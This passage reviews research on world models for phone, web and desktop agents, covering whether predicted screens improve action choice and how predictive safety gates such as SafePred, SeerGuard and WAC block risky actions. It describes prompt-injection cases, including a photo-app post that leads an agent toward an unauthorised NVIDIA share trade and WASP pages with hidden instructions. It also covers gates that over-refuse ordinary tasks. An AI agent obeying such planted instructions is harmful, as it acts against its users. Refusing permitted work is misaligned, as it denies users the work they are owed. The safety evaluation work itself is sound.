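The first experiment changed only the judge and kept the candidate actions and predictions the same, so it did not measure whether the predictions improved the choice of action. For each of 3,000 steps from AndroidControl's recordings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed up to three actions, and Code2World predicted the screen after each one. A choice counted as correct if it matched what the person in the recording did.

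The proposer's own first choice was correct in 43.8% of steps, and at least one candidate was correct in 56.1%, so a perfect judge could have gained 12.3 points. The actual changes, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Judge | Change from the first choice |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the proposer itself | −1.4 points (−2.3 to −0.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.7 points (+0.6 to +2.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.5 points (+1.3 to +3.8) |

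The same predictions thus improved results with two judges and worsened them with the third. Their format also mattered, since the gain with Opus 4.8 fell from 2.5 points to 1.2 when Tang and colleagues converted Code2World's output into an accessibility tree or plain text. Longer rollouts didn't increase the gain, which was 1.8 points at two steps and 1.9 at three, although the confidence intervals overlap a good deal.

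Opus 4.8 overrode the proposer in 797 of the 3,000 steps, and in 366 of those the override turned a wrong choice into a right one or the reverse. The net gain of 2.5 points is only 75 steps, so Opus must have corrected about 220 choices and spoiled about 145. These gains are measured against the proposer's first choice, not against the same judge without predictions, so some of the improvement may come from Claude's own view of the candidates.

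An agent that knew which overrides to trust could keep the 220 helpful ones and avoid the 145 harmful ones. Tang and colleagues looked for a signal that would separate the two groups. The best signals they found require comparing the predictions with the screen that followed the person's action, which an agent can't see before it acts. None of the signals available beforehand was reliable across judges, and the proposer's confidence helped little.

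An irrelevant difference between predictions can affect how actions are ranked. In one example, a task about enrolling in an online course, two candidate clicks had the same effect, but the world model predicted a different screen for each and the judge gave them different scores.

### Training an evaluator with and without predictions

To measure whether predicted screens improve the choice of action, Tang and colleagues built an evaluator that scores actions without them, called Direct Action Ranking (DAR). DAR is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that outputs a number instead of text. It reads the goal, the current screenshot, the list of visible elements and one candidate action, then scores that action. They trained it on 26,365 recorded steps, each with candidates from a proposer and a label for whether each candidate matches the person's action.

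The training loss has two parts:

L = L_rank + 0.5 · L_match

For a step in which candidate c is the only correct one, the first part is

L_rank = −log [ exp(e_c) / Σ exp(e_j) ]

where e_j is the score of candidate j and the sum runs over all candidates for that step. Scores of 2 for the right action and 1 for a wrong one give a loss of 0.31, and so do scores of 12 and 11. This part therefore trains only the order and the gaps, which is what the choice depends on. L_match judges every candidate by itself, which puts scores from different screens on a common scale and also lets the model learn from steps where all the candidates are wrong.

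#### How to read the AUROC

The main measure for this test is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An agent can choose badly even when its scores have a high AUROC, because AUROC pools candidate actions from different screens, while the agent chooses among candidates for a single screen. Suppose that on one screen the right action scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3, and on another the right action scores 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right action scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong action, so the AUROC is 0.83. But an agent that takes the highest-scoring action would choose correctly only on the first screen.

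#### Results

Ranking the candidates by DAR's scores gave an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.775 for the proposer's confidence. DAR also raised the share of correct choices from 43.8% to 50.1%. This gain was about half of what a perfect judge could have achieved, while lookahead with Opus 4.8 had achieved about a fifth.

Tang and colleagues then trained a second evaluator that was identical to DAR except that it also received the predicted screen. They did this for two sets of candidates from different proposers. The predictions changed AUROC by −0.0003 on one set and +0.0005 on the other, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about 0.004. DAR had little room to improve, but even a gain of 0.004 would have removed only about a tenth of its remaining ranking errors.

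This result is understandable because the world model works from the current screen and the action, which the evaluator already has, so its prediction contains no new observation of the app. The prediction can add only what the world model learned in training, or reasoning that the evaluator would otherwise have to do. After training on 26,000 examples, DAR could evidently recognise the actions that people take without either.

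A developer could also use the same labels to train the proposer. Further training on the recorded actions raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, from 61.4% to 65.4%, but reduced the average number of distinct actions it proposed per step from 2.7 to 1.3. DAR still added 2.7 points to the trained proposer's accuracy. Training the proposer on only 2,000 examples lowered its accuracy to 48.0%. A DAR model trained on the same amount of data improved the choice of action by 3.8 points, though it chose from a different set of candidates.

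### Whole tasks

Tang and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing an action while an agent worked through complete tasks. The agent could take the proposer's first choice, use lookahead with a prompted judge, or use DAR. For lookahead, the judge was either a separate model or the proposer itself. Success rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Benchmark and proposer | First choice | Lookahead, separate judge | Lookahead, proposer as judge | DAR |
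|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 23.0% | 34.5% |
| AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 35.3% |
| AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 40.8% | 46.6% |
| MiniWob, Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.5% | 38.9% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| MiniWob, Qwen3-VL-235B | 43.5% | 40.8% | 39.1% | 44.4% |

On AndroidWorld, DAR performed best with all three proposers, although its training candidates came from a fourth. The evidence for its smallest lead over lookahead, 4.3 points, is weak, with a p-value of 0.049 before any correction for nine comparisons, but the evidence for its other leads is clearer. Replacing Code2World with gWorld changed lookahead's results by between −0.5 and +4.3 points, and DAR stayed ahead each time.

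Lookahead improved on the agent's first choice of action in most of these tests. About half of its 7-point gain for Llama-4 Maverick came from 13 tasks involving system settings, where success rose from 13% to 44%. These tasks suit a world model because a settings screen shows most of what determines the next screen. However, DAR reached 64% on the same tasks.

#### Korean apps

Tang and colleagues also tested the same trained evaluator, DAR, without retraining, on 488 recorded steps from 14 Korean-language apps that were missing from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the proposer, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for the proposer's confidence and 0.58 to 0.69 for lookahead. Lookahead ranked the candidates worse than the proposer's confidence did in all twelve combinations of proposer, world model and judge.

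The pooled measure probably exaggerates the difference. DAR's training included a term that makes scores comparable between screens, but a prompted judge was not trained this way. If the judge's scores run higher on one screen than on another, its AUROC falls even when it ranks the candidates correctly on both. Still, the results don't support the idea that predictions become more useful when the apps are unfamiliar to the evaluator.

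#### MiniWob

Xiao and colleagues tested WebWorld on 98 tasks from MiniWob, a set of short browser exercises, with mixed results. They compared lookahead with a separate DAR model trained on recordings of people using websites. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the proposer, lookahead beat DAR by 6.9 points. With the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, DAR beat lookahead by 3.6 points but was less than a point better than the proposer's first choice.

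Tasks that involve dates account for part of this. The two proposers solved 85% and 90% of them on their own, but none with any version of lookahead. DAR solved only 18% and 62%. A drop from 90% to zero looks more like a systematic fault in handling date fields than ordinary prediction error. But lookahead raised the smaller proposer's success on text tasks from 26% to 48%, where DAR reached 27%, and on forms from 10% to 32%, where DAR reached 18%.

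### What the comparison leaves open

The matched training test is the only part of the paper that measures whether predictions improve the choice of action. Its labels record what one person did, not which actions would have worked. If the person reached a page through a menu, for example, a shortcut to the same page is labeled "wrong". An accurate prediction would show that the two actions are equally good, which doesn't help an evaluator reproduce the label.

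Some of the published examples may involve this problem. In 12 steps, the proposer, lookahead and DAR all chose different actions, and DAR's matched the recorded one. In five of these steps, lookahead chose to reopen an app, which may sometimes have been another way to reach the goal. In six, the recorded action was a scroll. A world model has to invent what is below the visible part of the screen, while an evaluator can learn that scrolling is the usual next step when the target isn't visible.

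The AUROC is also a poor guide to success on whole tasks. When Tang and colleagues trained DAR without L_match, its AUROC fell only from 0.957 to 0.934, but its success rate on AndroidWorld fell by 6 points. A version based on GLM-4.1V had a slightly higher AUROC than one based on MiMo-VL but a lower success rate. A change in AUROC of less than 0.001 therefore doesn't prove that predictions would make no difference on whole tasks, as the paper acknowledges. Its whole-task experiments compare a trained evaluator with a prompted one and don't include the evaluator trained with predictions, so DAR's lead combines the effect of training with the effect of leaving out the predictions.

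Finally, the matched test covers only the next screen. Some consequences appear later, for example when a customer learns only at checkout that a shop doesn't deliver to their address. An evaluator that looks one step ahead would miss such consequences whether or not it receives a prediction.

### How both findings can be right

Simulation was crucial for WebDreamer and did not help DAR. These results are compatible because the two studies gave predictions to very different evaluators. WebDreamer's evaluator had not been trained for the task and apparently benefited from an explicit description of each outcome, whereas DAR's had learned from thousands of examples which action to prefer. Under the definition of decision value, the same world model can help the first evaluator and not the second.

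Other results fit this explanation. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, predictions helped a prompted GPT-4o agent, but a trained evaluator that used no predictions ranked actions best. Xu and colleagues found that predictions improved the performance of phone agents in a simple agent program but reduced it in one that did more reasoning of its own.

The studies also differ in the interface, the form of the prediction and the measure of success, so the evaluator may not be the whole explanation. The most direct test would be to train an evaluator like DAR for VisualWebArena and add WebDreamer's predictions to it, but nobody has done this.

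Predictions may also be more useful during training than when the agent runs. The latent model of Yu and colleagues makes no predictions at run time, but training it to predict the next screen made it somewhat better at choosing actions. Prediction may not account for all of this gain. The model sees the candidate actions in random order and has to predict the screen that follows the recorded action, so it must first work out which candidate that is. The prediction task therefore also trains it to choose the right action.

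### When the judge sees the real next screen

Current world models might have low decision value simply because they are inaccurate. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* by showing a judge the actual result of each candidate action instead of a prediction. For each candidate, they saved the state of the virtual machine, carried out the action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. The judge then used the screenshots to choose among the candidates.

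They used 360 desktop tasks from OSWorld and paired each one with a tutorial. For 110 tasks, an annotator found a tutorial online and followed it to check that it worked. For the other 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote one after seeing the task and the first screenshot. The proposer suggested three actions per step, and the same model acted as the judge. Success rates with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs, were:

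| What the agent used, all with tutorials | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposed action, no judge | 45.6% | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| Three actions and a judge | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Plus text predictions, one step | 40.2% | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| Plus the real next screen | 43.1% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| Plus the next three real screens | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

Even three real screens added only 0.6 to 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Text predictions made the smallest model clearly worse. Nguyen and colleagues examined the failures and found that the judge often did not recognise progress or completion in the screens it received, so a better world model would not have solved the problem.

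R-WoM's lead over reactive agents held up with newer Claude models, but Mei and colleagues never tested a judge with tutorials and no rollouts. Nguyen and colleagues did so in this experiment, rebuilding the method with their own models. When the judge had tutorials and the proposer did not, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded in 47.9% of tasks without rollouts and in 45.8% to 48.0% with them, depending on the horizon. Qwen3.8-27B scored 67.1% without rollouts and 65.5% to 66.5% with them. This suggests that much of R-WoM's gain came from giving the judge tutorials.

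The conclusion holds only when the agent has a good tutorial. Without one, both text predictions and real screenshots helped Qwen3-VL-32B. Real outcomes also clearly helped GPT-4o in the test by Chae and colleagues, which used no tutorials. A tutorial written for the exact task is close to a plan, so an agent that has one has less need to explore outcomes.

Qwen3.8-27B, the newest of the three models, was also the best. The evidence is thinner for proprietary models from 2026, but the screen-generating world models that Yu and colleagues tried made little difference to GPT-5.6. Stronger agents gained less in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, as they did in the WebShop test by Ashok and colleagues. In Tang's experiments, the gain from lookahead with a separate judge shrank from 7.2 points for the weakest proposer to 1.4 for the strongest, and DAR's gain shrank from 16.4 to 5.8.

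### When the agent decides whether to simulate

In all of these systems, a fixed program calls the world model and passes the results to the evaluator. An agent could instead treat the world model as a tool and decide when to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this approach with nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-VL families in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026).

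None of the tasks involved a website or an app. Four required actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, moving through rooms to a target, handling objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator for these was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Another four were sets of questions about images, for which the video generator Wan2.1 produced the imagined scenes.

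Use of the simulator varied widely. On the image questions, five of the nine models called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. On the action tasks, the share of attempts with at least one call ranged from 7% for the smallest Qwen model to over 99% for Llama-4 Maverick. The average success rates on the action tasks were:

| Model | Attempts using the simulator | No simulator | Optional simulator | Required simulator |
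|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Optional access helped only the two GPT-5 models, and by no more than two points. The abstract reports losses of up to 5%, but the table shows drops of 6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 8 for Llama-4 Maverick. Accuracy on the image questions hardly changed for any model.

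The turn limit explains the sharp drop when simulation was required more simply than poor judgement does. Each attempt was limited to 15 turns, and in the published procedure a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which apparently left about two turns for acting. A lookahead agent such as WebDreamer doesn't face this trade-off, because its simulations take time and computation but no real steps.

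Qian and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare attempts with and without the simulator and label why the outcome had changed. GPT-4o's main label agreed with human labels in 82% of 60 cases. In the action tasks, common problems were repeating the same actions, planning repeatedly without making progress, and misreading the simulated result. The abstract gives the rate of misused predictions as about 15%. Attempts with more simulator calls also succeeded less often, though this may only be because agents call the simulator more on hard tasks.

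The counts of cases where the simulator "helped" or "hurt" include any difference between two runs, even if the simulator did not cause it. On 3DSRBench, a set of image questions, GPT-5 is listed as helped in 6.9% of cases and hurt in 6.5%, although it never called the simulator. At least some of the other models' changes must also be random.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in what they call foresight governance, which means deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and knowing when to act on it. A fixed lookahead loop makes the first decision for the agent by simulating every candidate that reaches that stage. One of their proposed remedies is similar, in that the agent forms several hypotheses and simulates each one instead of using the simulator to confirm a single guess. Interpreting the result remains difficult even in a fixed loop, as the experiment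 with real screenshots showed. Qian and colleagues also suggest training agents to use simulators by rewarding calls that provide useful information and penalizing repeated ones, so that the agents don't learn to simulate everything.

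## Using predictions to stop irreversible actions

The tests in the last section measured whether predictions help an agent pick the best of several actions. Before an irreversible action, such as ordering the sneakers while white is still selected, the agent may need to reject every option, which it can't do by ranking them alone.

A gate is a check that can stop an action before the agent executes it. In a predictive gate, the world model predicts the outcome of action a, an evaluator turns the prediction into a risk r(a), and the agent executes the action only if

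r(a) ≤ τ

where τ is a fixed limit. If the risk is higher, the agent can revise the action, for example by selecting black and blue first. It can gather information, such as by opening the cart to see what it holds. Or it can ask the person, for instance when the only suitable pair costs 95 dollars and the limit is 90.

The limit should depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong order costs H, an unnecessary stop costs F, and the action is harmful with probability p. Executing it has an expected cost of pH and stopping it (1 − p)F, so the agent should stop when

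p / (1 − p) > F / H

If a wrong order is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the agent should stop when the probability that the order is wrong is above 1/21, or about 5%.

A gate needs more accurate scores than a ranking. In the last section, wrongly predicting a price of 95 dollars on both pages left the ranking unchanged, but the same error would make a gate with a 90-dollar limit block the purchase. The agent also can't rely on the models' confidence to decide when to intervene, since Tang and colleagues found no signal that reliably separated helpful overrides from harmful ones in advance.

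### Checking a purchase in WebShop

In WebShop, clicking Buy ends the task, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. For *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had the agent simulate this click first. If the world model predicted success, the agent bought the product. Otherwise it went back to the shop and continued. They varied the maximum number of checks per task, with these success rates:

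| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

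Every agent did better with checks than without. Four did best with two or four checks and lost part of the gain when allowed more, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did best with 50.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in the agent's behaviour. Each failed check adds to the history that the agent reads, which shifts its later actions away from those the world model was trained on, so the model's predictions match real outcomes less well. They recommend two to ten checks.

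Repeated attempts could also cause the decline without any change in behaviour. If the world model wrongly approves a bad purchase 20% of the time, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes two bad purchases has a 36% chance of getting at least one approved. With ten bad purchases, this rises to 89%.

GPT-4-turbo's gain is the largest in the table and the least certain. No single number of tasks up to 200, the size of the test set, could produce all five of its percentages, so they probably come from different sets of tasks. GPT-4o's percentages are consistent with about 109 tasks, so its gain of 7.3 points amounts to about eight tasks.

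The experiment measures only task success. A wrong purchase and no purchase both count as failures, so the results don't show how many bad orders the gate stopped or how many good ones it delayed. The world model had also trained on 70,000 runs in the same shop, and even there its predictions exactly matched only 77–79% of the shop's replies. It learned from those runs to predict both the next page and task success, so it is partly a trained evaluator. The experiment doesn't compare it with an evaluator trained on the same runs without learning to predict pages.

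### WAC: revising an action before taking it

In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier lookahead agents for having to execute one of their candidate actions even when all are bad. Their agent, WAC, adds a feedback loop to WebDreamer.

In WAC, a language model first decides whether the agent needs advice on the current page. If so, the world model suggests in words what to do next. The agent then proposes, filters and simulates actions as WebDreamer does, looking one step ahead. A judge answers a fixed set of questions about each simulated result to produce a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives a written reason. If any action reaches the required score, WAC executes the best one. Otherwise, it returns the low-scoring actions and the reasons to the proposer, which suggests new actions. The best earlier candidates stay in the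 set, and the loop repeats up to a limit.

When WAC reaches that limit, it executes the highest-scoring action anyway. If every option would buy the wrong shoes, WAC only delays the purchase. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, includes a gate that can refuse every option. The gate is a prompted model that judges each action from the current screen, without predicting the next screen, and blocks actions that are unsafe or unrelated to the task. The agent can revise a blocked action, but the task ends if the gate approves nothing within a fixed number of attempts.

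With Qwen3-VL-Plus in every role, WAC solved 24.5% of 233 VisualWebArena tasks, while WebDreamer and a reactive agent each solved 22.7%. On Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, WAC solved 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7%, and the reactive agent 12.7%. WAC solved four more tasks than WebDreamer on each benchmark.

Shen and colleagues also tested the parts by adding them one at a time on 56 tasks from the classifieds site. WebDreamer solved 32.1%. Adding the feedback loop raised this to 33.9%, and adding the world model's advice raised it to 35.7%, an increase of one task each time. A version that began with only one proposed action also reached 35.7%, which suggests that feedback can replace some of the repeated sampling.

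The paper calls the loop risk-aware, but its judge scores progress on the task. An action that completes the task and also exposes the person's address could score 1. Shen and colleagues don't report how often WAC misses harmful actions or flags harmless ones, so the results don't show whether it makes an agent safer.

### SafePred: harm that appears later

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that needs a newer version of Python for a project and upgrades the one the operating system uses. The next screen shows a successful installation, so a gate that predicts only that screen would approve the upgrade. But package managers and other services depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

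SafePred's world model therefore writes two predictions for each action, one about the next screen and one about the effect on the whole task, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that the agent can't undo. The model then lists the safety rules that these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the risk is too high, the agent receives the reasons, revises its plan and proposes another action.

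Chen and colleagues tested the gate with a GPT-4o agent on 100 desktop tasks from two categories of the OS-Harm benchmark, prompt injection and model misbehaviour. The agent followed the safety rules in 87% of tasks without a gate, 99% with SafePred, and 93% with HarmonyGuard, which makes no predictions. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent, compliance rose from 54.8% without a gate to 97.6% with SafePred, compared with 92.9% with HarmonyGuard.

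The evidence on delayed harm is weaker. The agent already followed the rules on 41 of the 44 relevant OS-Harm tasks without a gate, so SafePred's perfect score is a gain of three tasks. The number of these tasks completed successfully rose by one, from 10 (22.7%) to 11 (25%). The paper reports a rise to 35.0%, but that is SafePred's success rate over all 100 tasks, and subtracting the successes on tasks with immediate risks leaves 11 of 44.

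Chen and colleagues also had several gates label individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred labeled 90.6% of the steps correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety model that makes no predictions, labeled 89.4% correctly and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the safe ones. SafePred must therefore have caught more of the harmful steps, but the paper doesn't report what share it missed. The two gates use different language models, so predictions may not explain the difference.

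### SeerGuard: ending the task

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety gate for phone agents. The gate first screens the person's request and rejects it if it is openly harmful. Then, before each action, an 8-billion-parameter world model takes the screenshot and the proposed action, describes the likely result in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. The gate ends the task at the first unsafe label, without revising the action or asking the person.

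In one case from the SeerGuard paper, a post in a photo app contains an instruction to buy 100 shares of NVIDIA. The agent follows it and tries to open a trading app. SeerGuard predicts an unauthorised trade and stops the agent, while its base model, without the additional training, labels the action as safe.

The training data contains 148,000 examples, with two safe ones for every unsafe one. Recordings of risky actions on phones are scarce, so language models wrote some of the examples as text. In one, an agent asked to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon clicks the checkout button, which is labelled "unsafe" because the payment is unauthorised. Asking the person to confirm would be reasonable, but refusing would make the agent useless for shopping.

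#### Missed harms and false alarms

The main test used MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. The paper combines the results into weighted scores, one of which is

risk cost = α · HC + (1 − α) · LR

where HC is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completed and LR is the share of low-risk tasks that it refused. Since the paper gives the score for several values of α, one can solve for both shares. For GPT-5.1 without SeerGuard, the scores are 0.301 at α = 0.8 and 0.192 at α = 0.5, so HC is 37% and LR is 1%. A second score gives the share of low-risk tasks completed. The shares without and with SeerGuard work out as:

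| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions. But with it, the two stronger agents also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks, a much greater loss than the weighted scores suggest.

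A separate test on MobileRisk used 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings of phone tasks. SeerGuard's world model flagged 81 of the unsafe recordings, but also 41 of the safe ones. It was also poor at identifying the first unsafe step, which matters because a warning that comes after a harmful step is too late to stop it. The model averaged 0.36 on a score that gives 1 for the exact step and 0 for a guess five or more steps away.

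The same test suggests that learning to predict screens does not by itself teach a model to recognise danger. The base model detected 65 of the 102 unsafe recordings without further training, and 52 after training only to predict screen changes. SeerGuard's training added safety labels, but the paper has no version with those labels and without the predictions, so it is unknown how much the predictions improve decisions.

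SeerGuard's checks take about 1.7 seconds per action, but the average task time with Qwen3-VL-8B fell slightly, from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, because refused tasks end early.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A gate catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of the others:

| | Gate stops it | Gate allows it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
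| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The gate stops 65 actions, but only 16 of them (about 25%) are harmful. Harmless actions are so much more common that the small share stopped by mistake outnumbers the harmful ones stopped. Someone who has to review all 65 might start approving them without reading, which would cancel the benefit of stopping the 16 harmful ones.

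Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The gate judges 94.7% of the 1,000 actions correctly, while a gate that approves everything would judge 98% correctly. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on recorded tasks and found the same problem. Several models stayed fairly accurate when predicting risks more than one action ahead, but detected far fewer of the risky actions.

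False alarms also add up over a task. If each harmless action has an independent 5% chance of triggering one, a harmless task of 20 actions has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). That may be tolerable if the agent only has to revise an action, but a gate like SeerGuard's would end the task.

Checking only irreversible actions can reduce false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible and all 20 harmful ones are among them. A gate that checks only those 100 still catches 16 harmful actions, but raises four false alarms instead of 49. The WebShop gate takes this approach by checking only the purchase. On an unfamiliar site, though, the agent must first recognise which actions it can't undo, and any it misses will go unchecked.

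### Advice or an enforced gate

Zhao and colleagues also compared ways of using the predictions. An agent could act without any, consult the world model when it wanted to, or have every eligible action go through a gate that blocked risky ones until it revised them. In each case the same language model did the predicting and the acting. On HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office work, the scores out of 100 were:

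| Agent | Safety: none | Advice | Gate | Completion: none | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The safety score falls when the agent uses tools, files or information outside its permitted limits. The gate raised this score for all four agents, while advice lowered it for two. Agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their action afterwards, but the new action was rarely safer. The gate's effect varied in a second benchmark of simulated household tasks. The share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, while GLM's fell from 28% to 21%.

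The gate was also expensive. On HarnessAudit, it raised the average number of tokens per task from about 135,000 to 850,000.

Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. A high safety score is therefore not evidence that a gate's predictions are correct, because an agent that does very little breaks few rules.

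### What the predicted screen doesn't show

Even a perfect prediction of the next screen can omit the harm an action causes. When an agent reschedules a meeting, the calendar shows the new time but not the emails that the server sends to 40 guests. When it accepts a free trial, the page shows "Welcome", but the first charge follows a month later. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes old log files. The agent sees an empty folder, but nobody can use those logs in a later audit.

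A text prediction can mention such effects if the world model has information about them. This might come from a manual, which might state that saving a meeting notifies the guests. SafePred's second prediction is meant to cover such effects. But the model has no access to the shop's database or to contract terms it hasn't seen. If the page doesn't show whether the trial renews, the prediction is a guess, and the agent would do better to open the terms.

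The predictor may also share the agent's mistakes. WAC uses the same language model for the agent and the predictor, and so did Zhao and colleagues in their main experiments. If that model wrongly treats "Express order" as a link to a summary page, the agent clicks it and the predictor predicts the summary page. In the example with 20 harmful actions, a gate with an 80% detection rate misses four. If the errors that led the agent to those 20 actions also affect the gate, it could miss all 20.

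Using a different model as the predictor should reduce this overlap, although two models trained on similar text may still make the same mistake. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and used other models for the predictions, the gate still improved safety but reduced the number of completed tasks.

A wrong prediction can also make an agent less careful. The 2026 survey *Towards Safe World Models* warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the world model predicted no risk, and the agent went ahead without further checks.

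### Dry runs and sandboxes

Some software can report what a command would do without doing it. For example, the file-copying program rsync has a dry-run option that lists the files it would copy or delete. This list is better evidence than a world model's prediction because the program itself produces it from the actual files. It can still be wrong if the files change before the real run or if the preview leaves out a side effect.

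A sandbox is a separate copy of the environment where the agent actually executes the action, so the result comes from the software itself. A sandbox would reveal that the Python upgrade breaks a system service, provided that the copy includes the service and someone tests it. But a sandbox can't safely include everything. Connecting it to the real email server would send the guests their messages, but without that connection the test can't show what would happen to those messages.

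Guan and colleagues built their world model because an agent using real software can't try several alternatives from the same state. This limit holds for a live shop, since an outside agent can't copy the server, but less so for a desktop, where Nguyen and colleagues saved and restored a virtual machine to see the real result of each candidate action.

Better evidence does not guarantee a safer agent. Zhao and colleagues replaced their world model's predictions with real results from a sandbox, again with Qwen3.5-27B. The safety score was 84.7 with sandbox results, 85.1 with predictions, and 76.8 with neither. Completion was 78.3 with sandbox results and 82.4 with predictions. Each sandbox test covered one action, so the agent could still break a rule later. The rules checked in the sandbox may also miss harm caused by several actions together.

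On a live shop, the closest thing to a dry run is often the order review page. It shows the item's actual colour, the full total and the delivery address, and opening it usually doesn't commit the person to buying anything. An agent that reads this page doesn't need a world model to find out what it is about to buy. Predictions are more useful when there is no such page, as with a one-click "Buy now" button. In that case, the agent can ask the person before it clicks.
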